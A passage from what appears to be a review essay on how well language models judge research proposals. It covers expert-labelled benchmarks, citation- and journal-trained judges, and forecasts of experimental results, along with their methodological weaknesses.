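But missing information can't explain most of the models' mistakes on weak proposals. The experts passed 8% of the proposals that the reviewers had rated weak, while the models passed 65% with the standard prompt. The models' false-positive rate was also 65% when Ho and colleagues used the experts' verdicts as the answer key instead of the reviewers' ratings.

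Part of this difference is strictness. The experts passed 26% of the 327 proposals, while the average model passed about 72%. But the experts were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Against the reviewers' labels, their balanced accuracy was 75%, compared with an average of 59% for the models and 69% for the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The bell-curve calculation gives the experts 87% on pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 gets 83% with the standard prompt and 68% with the strict one, so it isn't clear how far behind the experts the best models would be if leniency weren't a factor.

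A model might also be unaware of earlier research that an expert would know. Ho and colleagues tested this with ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature for each method in a proposal and scores the method from 0 to 10. With a cutoff of 5 or 6, ScholarEval passed every proposal for which it had found relevant literature on all the methods. With a cutoff of 8, it rejected 34% of the weak proposals and passed 73% of the strong ones. That is a balanced accuracy of 54%, compared with 52% for the standard prompt on the same 350 proposals and 58% for the strict one. Finding the relevant papers therefore doesn't seem to be the main difficulty in this kind of judgment.

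Some models may have seen the original papers or their reviews during training. That should have made the test easier, but it doesn't seem to have changed the results much. Models whose training data ended before the 2026 submissions passed 77% of the weak proposals from that year, compared with 74% across all years.

### When experts want different things

Soundness is a fairly narrow standard. Researchers choosing between two sound proposals must also decide which one matters more, and labelers often disagree about that. *TASTE*, the set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, tests this kind of choice.

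Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired them, such as how to test defences against attacks that nobody has seen yet. It then wrote new proposals for 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored three proposals per question from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard that researcher's discussion.

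Agreement over all preferences was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. It rose only among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and with about 70 comparisons at each stage, that rise could be due to chance. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement more, to 79% for proposals answering different questions and 83% for proposals answering the same question, though the 83% is based on only 18 comparisons.

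Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or both found it confusing. In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Running the experiments could settle many of the disagreements about expectations, but not whether a feasible project is better than an important one, so those pairs may have no right answer for a model to find.

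The benchmark's filters leave out most of these hard cases. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the remaining labels. In many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate often compares one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both, but that was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs. One person supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could lose points by disagreeing with that researcher's particular preferences.

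### What the models got wrong on *TASTE*

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026, at 60%. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing could produce. If all 19 had been guessing independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one reached 60%, so the top score is weak evidence of skill on its own. Luck is a less convincing explanation, though, because Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

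Small differences between models mean little because the margin of error is ten points and the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The human estimate alone could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which surplus pairs Baig and colleagues removed.

Many of Fable 5's errors came from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It scored 60% overall and 69% on the other 74 pairs, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of these 18. Baig and colleagues had told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, because all the proposals did so well enough. The models saw the same instruction but often judged proposals on this basis anyway. They based 42% of their explanations on it for pairs that shared a question, compared with 5% for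 the rest. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

This looks more like a disagreement over criteria than a failure to understand the proposals. Someone who asks for research on a problem usually does want a proposal that addresses it. Such errors may be easy to fix by changing what the model sees, although 18 pairs are too few to be sure. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences was less reliable, since it helped only some models, and several seemed to learn shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

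The way the proposals were selected is another reason to expect low scores, regardless of the judges' skill. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a grader built on the same model cut these to 20. An AI agent then picked three, with some human feedback about variety. This process removed most of the proposals that looked bad to a language model before any researcher saw them. As with grants that the NIH had already funded, the remaining differences are harder to see than those in the original pool, and models in particular are likely to overlook them. Scores on *TASTE* may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would do the first round of screening.

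Neither the researchers nor the models had much time or context. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals of 200 to 250 words each and another hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Anyone about to spend four months on a project would normally read the related papers and ask colleagues who had tried something similar. The models worked from the text they were given and had no discussion partner, whereas each researcher had talked the proposals over with a colleague. The researchers agreed more often than chance only after that discussion. With more time and better tools, both scores might rise, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

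### Predicting which papers others will cite

Ranking proposals by citations avoids the need for a panel of experts. *TastyBench*, a small test from 2025, used this approach to check whether models can tell which ideas other researchers will find useful. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. All of them proposed new methods for reinforcement learning on language models, which trains the models by rewarding good answers.

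A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea. Judge models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which Co-Scientist also uses to rank hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at predicting the order. Changing the prompt to ask more directly about citations made no real difference.

A core idea of a sentence or two leaves out most of what an expert would want to know, so the creators tried giving the judge summaries of 300 to 400 words that covered the methods and technical approach. They did this for 25 papers with suitable full text, and the longer summaries barely helped. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods section, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real ranking. With so few papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere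 from about 0.2 to 0.7.

The introductions could have raised the score even if the summaries contained all the essential information about the ideas. Introductions often discuss the results, and authors write them after they know what worked. They also give a model more chances to recognise a well-known paper, and these judges were released more than a year after the papers. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because no human experts tried the same task. Every paper already had at least 20 citations, so the task didn't test whether a model could separate influential ideas from ones that everybody ignored.

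### The same work with and without results

The most direct test of transfer would give one model the same work twice, once with the results and once without. *SoundnessBench* and *TASTE* show models only proposals, and the longer extracts in *TastyBench* mix results with other information. Comparing scores from separate studies isn't a good substitute. The Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66% on full papers from ICLR 2025, while GPT-5.4 reached 70% on the proposals in *SoundnessBench*. That difference doesn't show that results are useless to a reviewer, because the two studies used different models and labels, and only *SoundnessBench* left out the borderline papers.

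Some experiments vary how much of a paper a model sees, but they remove parts other than the results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes an audit in which models review the same manuscripts with and without figures. The text reports the results in both versions, so a difference in scores would show how models use figures, not how well they can judge a plan.

*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a model answered questions about one paper while the researchers varied how much of it was available. The system also held four other papers. When only the title was available, the model described a different paper, using that paper's abstract, and didn't mention that it lacked information. A model given a paper without its results may similarly invent results and judge those. If so, a low score would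 be weak evidence of how well it can assess a plan.

A cleaner test would be fairly easy to run, because the full papers behind *SoundnessBench* are public. Researchers could form 500 pairs, each with one strong and one weak paper, and have the same model pick the better one from the full papers and then, in a separate session, from the extracts. Comparing pairs would remove the effect of leniency. Each accuracy score would have a standard error of about two points, so a drop from 85% to 75% would be easy to detect. If experts' accuracy fell by a similar amount when they saw only the extracts, missing information would be the likely cause. If only the model's accuracy fell, its skill at reviewing would depend on the results more than the experts' skill does.

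Researchers could also add a version with false results. In the addition study, they might change the seven-point gap to half a point and ask the model to rate only the plan. The plan would be the same in both versions, so any change in its rating would come from the reported results.

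## Does learning from the reception of published papers teach a model to pick ideas?

Training might make models better judges of proposals, but few proposals come with a reliable record of how good they were. Published papers leave a record of how they were received, through their citations and the prestige of the journals that accepted them. A model could learn from millions of these papers, and what it learns might help it judge untested ideas.

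In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to teach a model to pick ideas using the reception of published papers. They trained one model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used it to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by a paper's expected citations.

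### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, often before publication. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. In each of the 720,341 training pairs, the less-cited paper had at least eight fewer citations than the other, and at least 30% fewer. About 83% of the pairs were in physics.

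The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, then writes eight answers, each with reasoning and a choice. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training makes the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

The table shows results for the larger of the two main versions, which has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An answer counts only if it is right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

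| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Some of the improvement may come from answering more consistently. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained scored only 5.3% beforehand, far below chance, which suggests that it mostly chose by position. The 30-billion-parameter model probably did this less, but its scores before training may still understate its ability.

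OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no special training on citations, scored 81.6% on the first test, which is too close to 82.7% to show a real difference. Large general models may already have good judgment about papers, or they may remember which older papers became famous. Scientific Judge also seems to rely on memory. When it correctly chose a paper about Open3D, a software library from 2018, it wrote that the library had over 10,000 citations by 2025. Someone deciding in 2018 whether to build the library couldn't have known this.

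Memory can't explain the whole improvement, though, because accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers posted after the untrained model's release. The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, only 7 to 19 months after posting, so papers that take a decade to become influential would look like failures.

The ICLR result is less impressive than it looks because the pairs were easy. Tong and colleagues kept only the papers with the highest and lowest 10% of scores each year, and the typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One example paired a top-rated paper on what a type of neural network can compute with a rejected paper on building a sentiment dictionary for Amharic. A judge can pass this test without being able to rank the many submissions with scores in between.

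Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judge was relying only on famous authors or popular topics. One test used 541 pairs of papers from the same subfield and quarter of the year, with the same computer scientist linked to both. Another used 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, depending on the test and the size of the model, so the judge learned something beyond which authors and broad topics attract citations.

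However, it learned this from abstracts, which usually include the results. In one test pair, the judge correctly preferred a paper about a training method called GSPO, partly because the abstract reported that the method had improved a well-known family of models. The judge counted this as evidence that other people would use it. When the researchers were deciding whether to develop GSPO, they didn't know whether it would work, let alone which models it would improve. The abstract of the addition study would likewise include the seven-point gain, which is what the group would most like to know before starting.

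### Training a model to propose ideas

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, called the seed paper, and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. During training, it writes eight candidates for each seed paper. A small version of Scientific Judge, with 4 billion parameters, compares every candidate with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward for idea *i* is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

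*r*ᵢ = (1 ÷ (*G* − 1)) × Σ *s*(*i*, *j*), summed over every other idea *j*

Here *G* is the number of ideas in the group, and *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the judge prefers idea *i* to idea *j* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the seed paper is the addition study and the group has only four ideas. The judge might decide the six comparisons between these ideas as follows.

| Follow-up idea | Comparisons won | Reward |
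| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort the training data of a large chatbot by difficulty | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Try the same method on multiplication | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Find out why the order of the problems matters | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Repeat the study with a test that has fewer long problems | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Training then makes the model more likely to propose ideas like the top two and less likely to propose ideas like the bottom two. In this invented example, the judge ranks the repeat study last, even though that study could show that the original gain came from an unfair test.

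The average reward is always one half, because every comparison produces one win. Eight excellent ideas therefore get the same total reward as eight poor ones. The thinker learns which of its own ideas the judge ranks highest, but the reward doesn't indicate whether any of them is worth pursuing.

Tong and colleagues compared the thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training, using 200 seed papers from the same months as the training papers. The larger thinker, also with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on another 200 seed papers from later months. Against three leading models of the time, its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after.

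Tong and colleagues also trained a thinker with a judge that had no citation training. This thinker beat the version from before its training 73.0% of the time on the first set of seed papers and 70.5% on the later set. Since two equally good models would each win about half the time, most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. Training the judge on citations raised the thinker's win rate by 8.5 points on the first set and 12.5 on the later set. The judge may already have had some taste without citation training, or both thinkers may have learned to write the sort of abstract that language models rate highly.

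### Who decided that the ideas were better

Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided the winners by majority vote. They received the same prompt the judge had received during the thinker's training, with instructions to pick which of two "papers" had more citations. The test therefore shows that larger models, like the small judge used to train the thinker, favored its ideas. The larger models may share the small judge's biases, in which case they would favor the same flawed ideas.

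Tong and colleagues checked the panel on pairs of real papers, and it picked the more cited one 84.4% of the time. Those papers' abstracts described finished work, so the result doesn't establish that the panel is accurate on the thinker's abstracts, which describe work that nobody has started.

The thinker's abstracts also include made-up results. One seed paper argued that a popular way of training models to reason mostly strengthens abilities they already have, and the thinker responded by proposing to reward a model for exploring solutions it is unsure about. According to the abstract, the method found correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and science that had previously been out of reach, but nobody had run these experiments. The untrained version invented results too, probably because the prompt calls for an abstract like one in a typical academic paper. A reward based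 on these abstracts could favour whichever idea comes with the most impressive invented findings, much as AI reviewers rewarded invented ablation studies in Jr. AI Scientist's drafts.

The wording of an idea can also affect its score. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the thinker's proposal partly because it was "better-branded". *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) warns that a judge who sees only the final text can reward hiding earlier work and penalise citing it. In a blind study with 26 starting points, such a judge often couldn't tell an idea that someone had carried out from an untested one.

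To reduce the influence of wording, *TIGER* (2026) uses a separate model to rewrite each idea in neutral language before a reward model scores it. Each reward model learns from one researcher's ratings instead of citations, and the system subtracts points from ideas that repeat earlier work or would matter little even if they succeeded. Neutral rewriting could also help Scientific Thinker, but only if it removed the invented results.

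Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas, and they suggest implementing some of them. This would be an important check, since the human experts' scores for untested ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment poorly predicted how the projects would turn out. At the rate in that experiment, carrying out 20 ideas from the trained thinker and 20 from the untrained one would take about 4,100 hours.

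Other researchers have started using Scientific Judge to measure the quality of ideas. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a system to write long-term research proposals and reported that the proposals' predicted impact rose by up to 32 percentage points. The original grant proposals weren't public, so they compared the system's proposals with versions that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from award summaries and later papers. If the judge gives higher scores to fashionable topics or confident writing, a system can do better in this kind of comparison without producing better ideas.

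### Citation training without the results

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to avoid some of these problems. They argue that Tong and colleagues' judge could respond to surface features, such as how an abstract describes its results. They had a language model extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They then trained a reward model on half of these papers to predict which of five citation classes each paper fell into, from almost no citations a year to 40 or more.

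The reward model picked the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Its predictions correlated at 0.756 with the real order of the classes. A model can therefore learn to predict citations fairly well from a description of an idea. However, the descriptions still contain some hindsight, as do the extracts in *SoundnessBench*.

The citation classes are also the same for every topic in computer science. A modest paper on language models may get more citations than an excellent one in a small field, so the reward model could do well by recognising busy fields. Giving the model only the research goal, without the idea, could test this. If it did almost as well, it would mostly have learned which problems are popular.

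Kale and colleagues then used the reward model to train an idea generator, which proposed an idea for a given goal. Because all the candidates share the same goal, its popularity can't favor one over another, though a fashionable method still could. Language models compared the generated ideas with published ones for the same goal. By majority vote, they judged 51.66% of the trained generator's ideas to be impactful, up from 30.66% before training. Training the generator only to imitate published ideas lowered the figure to 26.61%. This is a more careful test than asking which of two abstracts would get more citations, but language models still made the decisions and nobody carried out the ideas.

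### Training on journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict where a paper was published, to avoid the delays and prestige effects of citations. They sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige and tested whether a model could name the right tier from a short research pitch.

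They had a language model condense published articles into pitches of 120–150 words. Each pitch covered the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the approach and the claimed main contribution. The model left out the results, the journal and the authors' names. But the claimed contribution can give the findings away. One pitch, about how employers view job applicants who list video gaming on their résumés, contains the phrase "actual hiring biases". Another includes the claim that the study reveals a "dark side" of working hard for one's family.

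In management research, Gong and colleagues compared journal editors and board members, junior researchers, and models on 120 pitches, 30 from each of four tiers.

| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Small model before training | 26.7% |
| 11 leading general models, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| 48 editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
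| Best of the 11 general models | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote on 103 pitches | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote on 89 pitches | 41.6% |
| Small model after training | 59.2% |

The small model, with 4 billion parameters, learned from 4,479 earlier pitches. The majority votes leave out ties, and each pitch had only about three ratings from editors or board members, so a larger panel might have done somewhat better. In the other seven fields, the best trained models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

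The four-tier task understates how well the general models judge pitches. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into one tier. When Gong and colleagues instead asked models to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before training and 84.3% after, while guessing would score 50%. So the untrained model could already rank pitches fairly well, and much of the gain from training on the original task may have come from learning where to draw the lines between tiers. The editors and board members also had trouble with the tiers, agreeing moderately about which pitches were better but hardly at all about the exact tier. Gong and colleagues report scores on pairs only for models, so we don't know how large the trained model's advantage over experts is in ranking ideas.

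The trained models may also have learned to guess the journal. In psychology, the second tier has only four journals, including the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* and *Psychological Methods*. The third includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and *Psychology of Women Quarterly*. A model that puts every pitch about the environment in the second tier and every pitch about happiness in the third will often be right without judging the quality of any idea. Several of the top-tier journals mainly publish reviews of earlier research, so a pitch that reads like a review could also give away its tier.

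Gong and colleagues reply that if surface clues were enough, models would do better than chance before training, since they probably have information about which journals are prestigious. But an untrained model may not connect a pitch to a journal, or a journal to the tier the researchers gave it, and training could teach it to do both. In a side experiment, Gong and colleagues gave models a prompt that contained lists of journals. The models often matched pitches to journals by topic and style, so the researchers left that prompt out of their main comparison.

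The skill also carried over poorly to other fields. GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% in management after training on management pitches but averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, and smaller models averaged about 33%. This could mean that standards for good research differ by field, or that the models had learned the topics of particular management journals. Researchers could check by testing the model only on journals left out of its training data.

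Gong and colleagues got a little more evidence by cutting the pitches to 40–60 words. A small version of GPT-4.1 fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had relied heavily on details or wording. The full GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had learned something that also works with a brief description of an idea, although even a brief description reveals the topic.

More reasoning didn't help. A model that Gong and colleagues trained to reason before answering reached only 40.3% in management, and GPT-5.5 did no better across the eight fields when it reasoned at length. This fits Leike's guess that some fuzzy tasks don't benefit from reasoning. But Scientific Judge learned to make predictions by reasoning, with about 160 times as many training examples, so the amount of data may also matter.

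Even a model that predicted journal tiers perfectly would partly be predicting how well a study was carried out and written up, which nobody knows when choosing an idea. Editors accepted finished manuscripts, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that poor execution can send a strong idea to a weaker journal, while excellent methods and writing can get a modest idea into a better one. They also warn that the models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work.

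### Value or visibility

Tong and colleagues defend learning from reception with the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. A citation is a small verdict from someone who had a reason to mention the work, and many citations together may even out individual quirks. The ICLR test supports this view, because training on citations made the judge better at predicting reviewers' scores, even though reviewers score anonymous submissions, usually before many citations have accumulated.

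But the judge also became better at predicting online attention, and its explanations often refer to visibility. It picked Google's report on the Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on extracting information from text, partly because of Google's "brand power". In another pair, it picked a report on a competitive language model over a paper on formal verification that it called rigorous but niche. Both predictions were correct, but they don't show that the chosen papers were better research.

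*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, adjusts citation counts for how widely others had already cited each paper's authors, so that prestige isn't mistaken for quality. Tong and colleagues' test with shared authors serves a similar purpose. Neither method removes the effect of fashion, because the same person can write one paper on a popular method and another on a neglected one.

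Fashion doesn't seem to account for everything the models learned. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers, though part of the gap may be due to its smaller training set. It still scored higher than the experts' majority vote, so some of what it learned still applied at least five years later, whether that was good taste or a sense of each journal's usual topics.

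Reception probably measures both value and visibility. Researchers seldom build on work they can't use, but among useful papers, the ones on crowded topics have more potential readers. This matters more for choosing research than for judging it. Suppose one follow-up to the addition study would get 100 citations, but another group is about to publish nearly the same result. A second follow-up would get 30 citations, and nobody else is likely to do it for years. A perfect predictor of citations would rank the first higher, even though a group choosing between them could add more with the second.

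A model also learns little from reception about ideas that failed before anyone wrote them up. Training on experimental outcomes can include those failures and depends less on fame, but someone must first run the experiments.

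## Can models predict which ideas will work before they are tested?

A forecast of an experimental result can be checked against the experiment, whereas review scores, citations and journal decisions all depend on what people thought of the work. Before running the addition study, the group could ask a model which copy will score higher and by how much, then compare its forecast with the result. An accurate forecast doesn't show that the question was worth asking, but it could save the group months of work on an idea that would fail.

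### Pairs of published methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from conference papers. Each question gives a research goal, such as getting round a chatbot's safety training, and describes two methods for reaching it. The judge must say which did better. Both methods come from the same paper, so the same researchers compared them under similar conditions. A language model wrote the descriptions, with instructions to leave out the results. Wen and colleagues counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They dropped ties, as well as pairs compared on fewer than three benchmarks.

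They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from before June 2024, when the model's original training data ended. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than that. The system could search for related papers, but only older ones. It picked the better method 77.0% of the time, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no training on pairs.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing, but this may be too harsh. An answer counted only if the model was right with the pair shown in both orders, so random guesses would score 25%, but a model that consistently followed some irrelevant preference would score 50%. If the untrained GPT-4.1 was consistent on, say, 80% of the pairs, it was right on 65% of those pairs. Training may therefore have improved its consistency as well as its judgment.

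The system could also have learned to pick the newer method, since authors usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. But Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older method had won. They then had a language model suggest other features that might influence the system's predictions, such as complexity, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. The system seems to rely on such features somewhat, but they don't explain most of its success.

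For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), though the difference could be partly luck. Still, the experts' score was poor for people who spent about nine minutes on each pair and mostly had publications on the topic. They agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random, so they seem to have had little shared sense of which methods would work.

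Wen and colleagues also tested the system on the still-unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. It correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas lost, always choosing the baseline might have worked just as well.

Much smaller models can also learn to make these comparisons. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10,600 pairs of methods for language tasks. One version learned to answer directly and another to reason first. As in Wen and colleagues' test, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better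 method whichever one was listed first.

| Test | Qwen3 before training | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason first | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language leaderboards | 25.3% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Leaderboards in other fields | 12.6% | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| Wen and colleagues' pairs | 20.1% | 63.4% | 67.5% | Not tested |

The trained models clearly beat GPT-5 on language tasks, but their advantage nearly disappeared in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. On the language test, the trained models gave the same answer whichever order the pair was presented in more than 85% of the time. If the best model was as consistent in the new fields, it was right on at most 58% of the pairs where it was consistent. The new pairs may also have been harder, because Mule and colleagues excluded near-ties from the language test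 but not from the test in other fields.

The best small model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without task-specific training, but Wen and colleagues' system, a larger model trained on that kind of pair, had reached 77.0% on a slightly different version of the test. So the small model's training carried over to another set of papers, though it scored below the larger model.

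The small model's explanations are less useful than its choices. The version that did best on outside tests often gave shallow reasons, such as calling one idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Such reasons would do little to help a researcher check a surprising forecast.

### Predicting how much a score will change

Choosing the better of two methods doesn't show how much better it is. A group may want to test an idea with a small chance of a large gain before one that will almost certainly help a little. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked five leading models to predict the score each idea would produce.

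Bansal and colleagues used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The tasks included identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they started with a working program that would have ranked near the middle of the leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four new programs, and wrote the code for all 12. Three language models did this on all eight tasks, which produced 288 ideas. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, they had 269 left to analyse.

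The predictors received the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact lines of code that would change. Bansal and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in score, measured in units of σ, the typical spread of outcomes on that task. Comparing changes instead of raw scores avoids giving models credit for predicting roughly what scores a task produces, which is important because simple statistics about each task already predict many scores, according to *MLE-World* (2026).

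In the table, R² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is 1σ larger.

| Predictor | R² | Slope | Right about the direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
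| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

An R² of 0.49 is useful to someone who has many candidate ideas and can run only a few. Under a simple bell-curve model, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked first would on average deliver 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. The benefit in a working system also depends on what else the system does. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest rise in an agent's average score, from 0.684 to 0.711, when a model chose which candidates to run.

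All five slopes are below 1, so the models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2σ. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would underestimate large changes, because they are partly luck, which can't be predicted. Its slope in this table would equal R². Every model's slope is higher than that, which means the models exaggerated the changes they predicted. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change for each 1σ of predicted change, which was about 0.8σ for Opus 5.5 and 0.6σ to 0.7σ for the other models. A group choosing what to run has only the forecast, so it should expect a somewhat smaller change than the model predicts.

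Accuracy varied widely by task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 for a task with tabular data to 0.02 for classifying leaves. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so a few extreme outcomes can change these figures considerably. In a task about predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed, one idea was to use a column containing the giver's username. This column nearly reveals whether a request succeeded, and using it raised the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 expected the score to fall. However, spotting a flaw in a dataset is a different skill from recognising a better method.

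Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would worsen the score but still look like changes a competent researcher might propose. This gave them more failures to study, but it may also have made prediction easier. Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1 and the predictions account for 0.49 of it, so R² is 0.49. If a group's real candidates were more alike, with a variance of 0.7, and the unpredictable part stayed at 0.51, R² would fall to 0.27. A narrower range also shrank the correlation for trainee pilots.

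Someone who knew only whether the instructions asked for each idea to help or harm would also have predicted the direction of the change correctly about three-quarters of the time. The predictors didn't have this information, but some of the harmful ideas may have been easy to recognise, though others weren't. One of GPT-6 Astra's ideas for making the dog-breed program worse was to constrain part of it ten times more strongly. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1σ. Models asked to improve a score also often proposed changes that didn't improve it, and only 52% of Kimi K3's ideas for doing so worked.

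The three models that proposed ideas didn't favour their own. After adjusting for how each model usually predicts, a model's forecast for its own idea was on average 0.01σ more optimistic than the other models' forecasts, with a margin of error of about 0.07σ. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that the model in *The AI Scientist* scored its own ideas too highly. Asking models to predict a measurable result, instead of rating how interesting or novel an idea is, may leave less room for this bias.

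More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, although the two margins of error overlap. The same three models were less accurate when they saw only the written idea and not the code. A group choosing between proposals usually has no code yet, so the main results may overstate how well these models would judge proposals.

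Each idea ran only once, and some outcomes might have changed if the same program had run again, so nobody knows how high R² could have been. Which model wrote the code mattered less. When Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 both implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them.

### Forecasts that may be memories

If the addition paper is online before a model's training ends, the seven-point gain may be in the model's training data. Asking the model to predict the result would then test its memory. This problem is called leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that leakage takes many forms and makes claims about models' forecasting ability hard to trust.

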